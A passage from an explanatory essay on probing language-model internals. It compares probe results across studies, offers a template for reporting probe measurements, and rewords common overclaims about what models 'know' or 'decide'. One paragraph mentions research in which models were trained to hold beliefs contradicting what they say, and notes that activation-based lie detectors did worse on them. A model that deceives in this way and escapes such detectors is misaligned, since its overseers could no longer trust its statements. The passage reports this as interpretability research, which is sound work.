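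| Gekhman and colleagues | Probably, even by its own logits, and slightly more by the probe |
| *The MASK Benchmark* | No, since it says YES to conclusions and to their opposites |
| Harding | It carries the information, but nobody has tested use |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accurate and sensitive to negation, but nobody has tested use |

### A template for reporting

Most of these disputes would be shorter if papers reported the measurement before naming it. Seven entries are enough, filled in here for the same case:

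| Entry | Qwen3-0.6B and validity |
|---|---|
| Site | Hidden state at layer 18, answer token, presumably before normalization |
| Reader | Logistic regression on rescaled coordinates |
| Training data | 1,200 conclusions from 30 proof structures, with one structure held out at a time |
| Score | AUROC 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976), accuracy 89.8% |
| Baselines | Word overlap 0.759, separate text encoder 0.642, conclusion without premises 0.817, output logits 0.887 |
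| Other sites tried | Every layer at two token positions; at most 0.60 through layer 4, about 0.95 from layer 16 |
| Intervention | None on internal vectors |

A fair summary would be that a linear probe can predict validity from this model's middle layers, that the output logits contain most of the same signal, and that nobody has tested whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

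The reader needs its own entry because different readers pick out different cases. Ruscio and Thompson used three readers to look for the right answer in the middle layers when a model was about to give a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens found it in 36.0% of failures, a lens fitted to each layer in 42.5%, and a trained probe in 30.2%. All three found it in 13.4% of failures. If their results were independent, that figure would be about 4.6%, so they do detect something in common, but most of the cases found by any one reader were missed by at least one other.

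A decodable answer is also not necessarily one the model was close to giving. Ruscio and Thompson paired failures where the logit lens could decode the right answer with failures where it couldn't, matching them on how far the right answer trailed. When they applied their edit, which gives the right answer its typical support, the decodable failures recovered less often than the others in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points.

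### Four overclaims, reworded

The claim that a model "knows it is wrong" is usually based on a probe that separates correct answers from errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided errors by how much the output changed when attention to the subject of the question was blocked. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is a strongly associated error, while guessing a birthplace for an obscure person is a weakly associated one. In LLaMA-3-8B, probes scored 0.93 on the weakly associated errors and 0.69 on the strongly associated ones. The subject's Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87 and 0.48, respectively.

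Only 16% of the model's errors were strongly associated. A single probe that scored 0.69 on those errors and 0.93 on the rest would get about 0.89 on all errors together, which would hide its weakness on the strongly associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. That is a reasonable reading of their probes, but both scores come from the last layer at the last token, and other studies found errors easier to detect at the tokens of the answer.

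There is some evidence of a signal closer to belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that truth probes predict whether a model will retract a wrong answer. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold beliefs that contradict what they say, and detectors that read activations did much worse on them than on models prompted to lie. A safer wording is: "A linear probe on the last layer separates correct answers from errors about unfamiliar subjects (0.93, against 0.87 for page views), and does much worse on errors that come from strong associations (0.69)."

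Saying "the model has no concept of X" applies a null result to the whole network. For the ant on the grid, the supported claim is: "Linear probes distinguished correct from incorrect final positions only slightly better than chance after four to six moves (AUROC 0.58), and better after two or three (0.70)." A stronger claim would need tests with nonlinear probes and at other token positions, along with an estimate of how strong a signal the test could have detected.

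A probe reads vectors that the model computes afresh for each prompt, so "X is stored in layer N" can mislead, because "stored" suggests the model's weights. The phrase also names a single layer when many often work well. Ruscio and Thompson took pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where the model answered only one correctly, and copied block outputs from the correct run into the incorrect one. Copying from late MLP blocks restored the right first token in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 39% to 74% for a band of middle layers and 21% to 45% for an early band. A paper can instead say that "a linear probe predicts X best at layer N, with similar scores from layer M onward", and report separately which layers changed the answer.

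Saying "the model decided before it reasoned" confuses our ability to predict an answer with a decision by the model. Anyone can predict that a careful calculation of 17 + 5 will end in 22, even though the calculation produces the answer. A model's answer is often easy to predict. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%.

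For the DeepSeek-R1 result described earlier, an accurate wording is: "An attention probe at layer 32 predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions throughout the reasoning." This average can't show whether the model had chosen its answer before the reasoning began. Showing that would require the probe's accuracy at the last prompt token and an experiment that replaces the reasoning with an argument for a different option. If the answer changes to match the new argument, the model had not yet decided.
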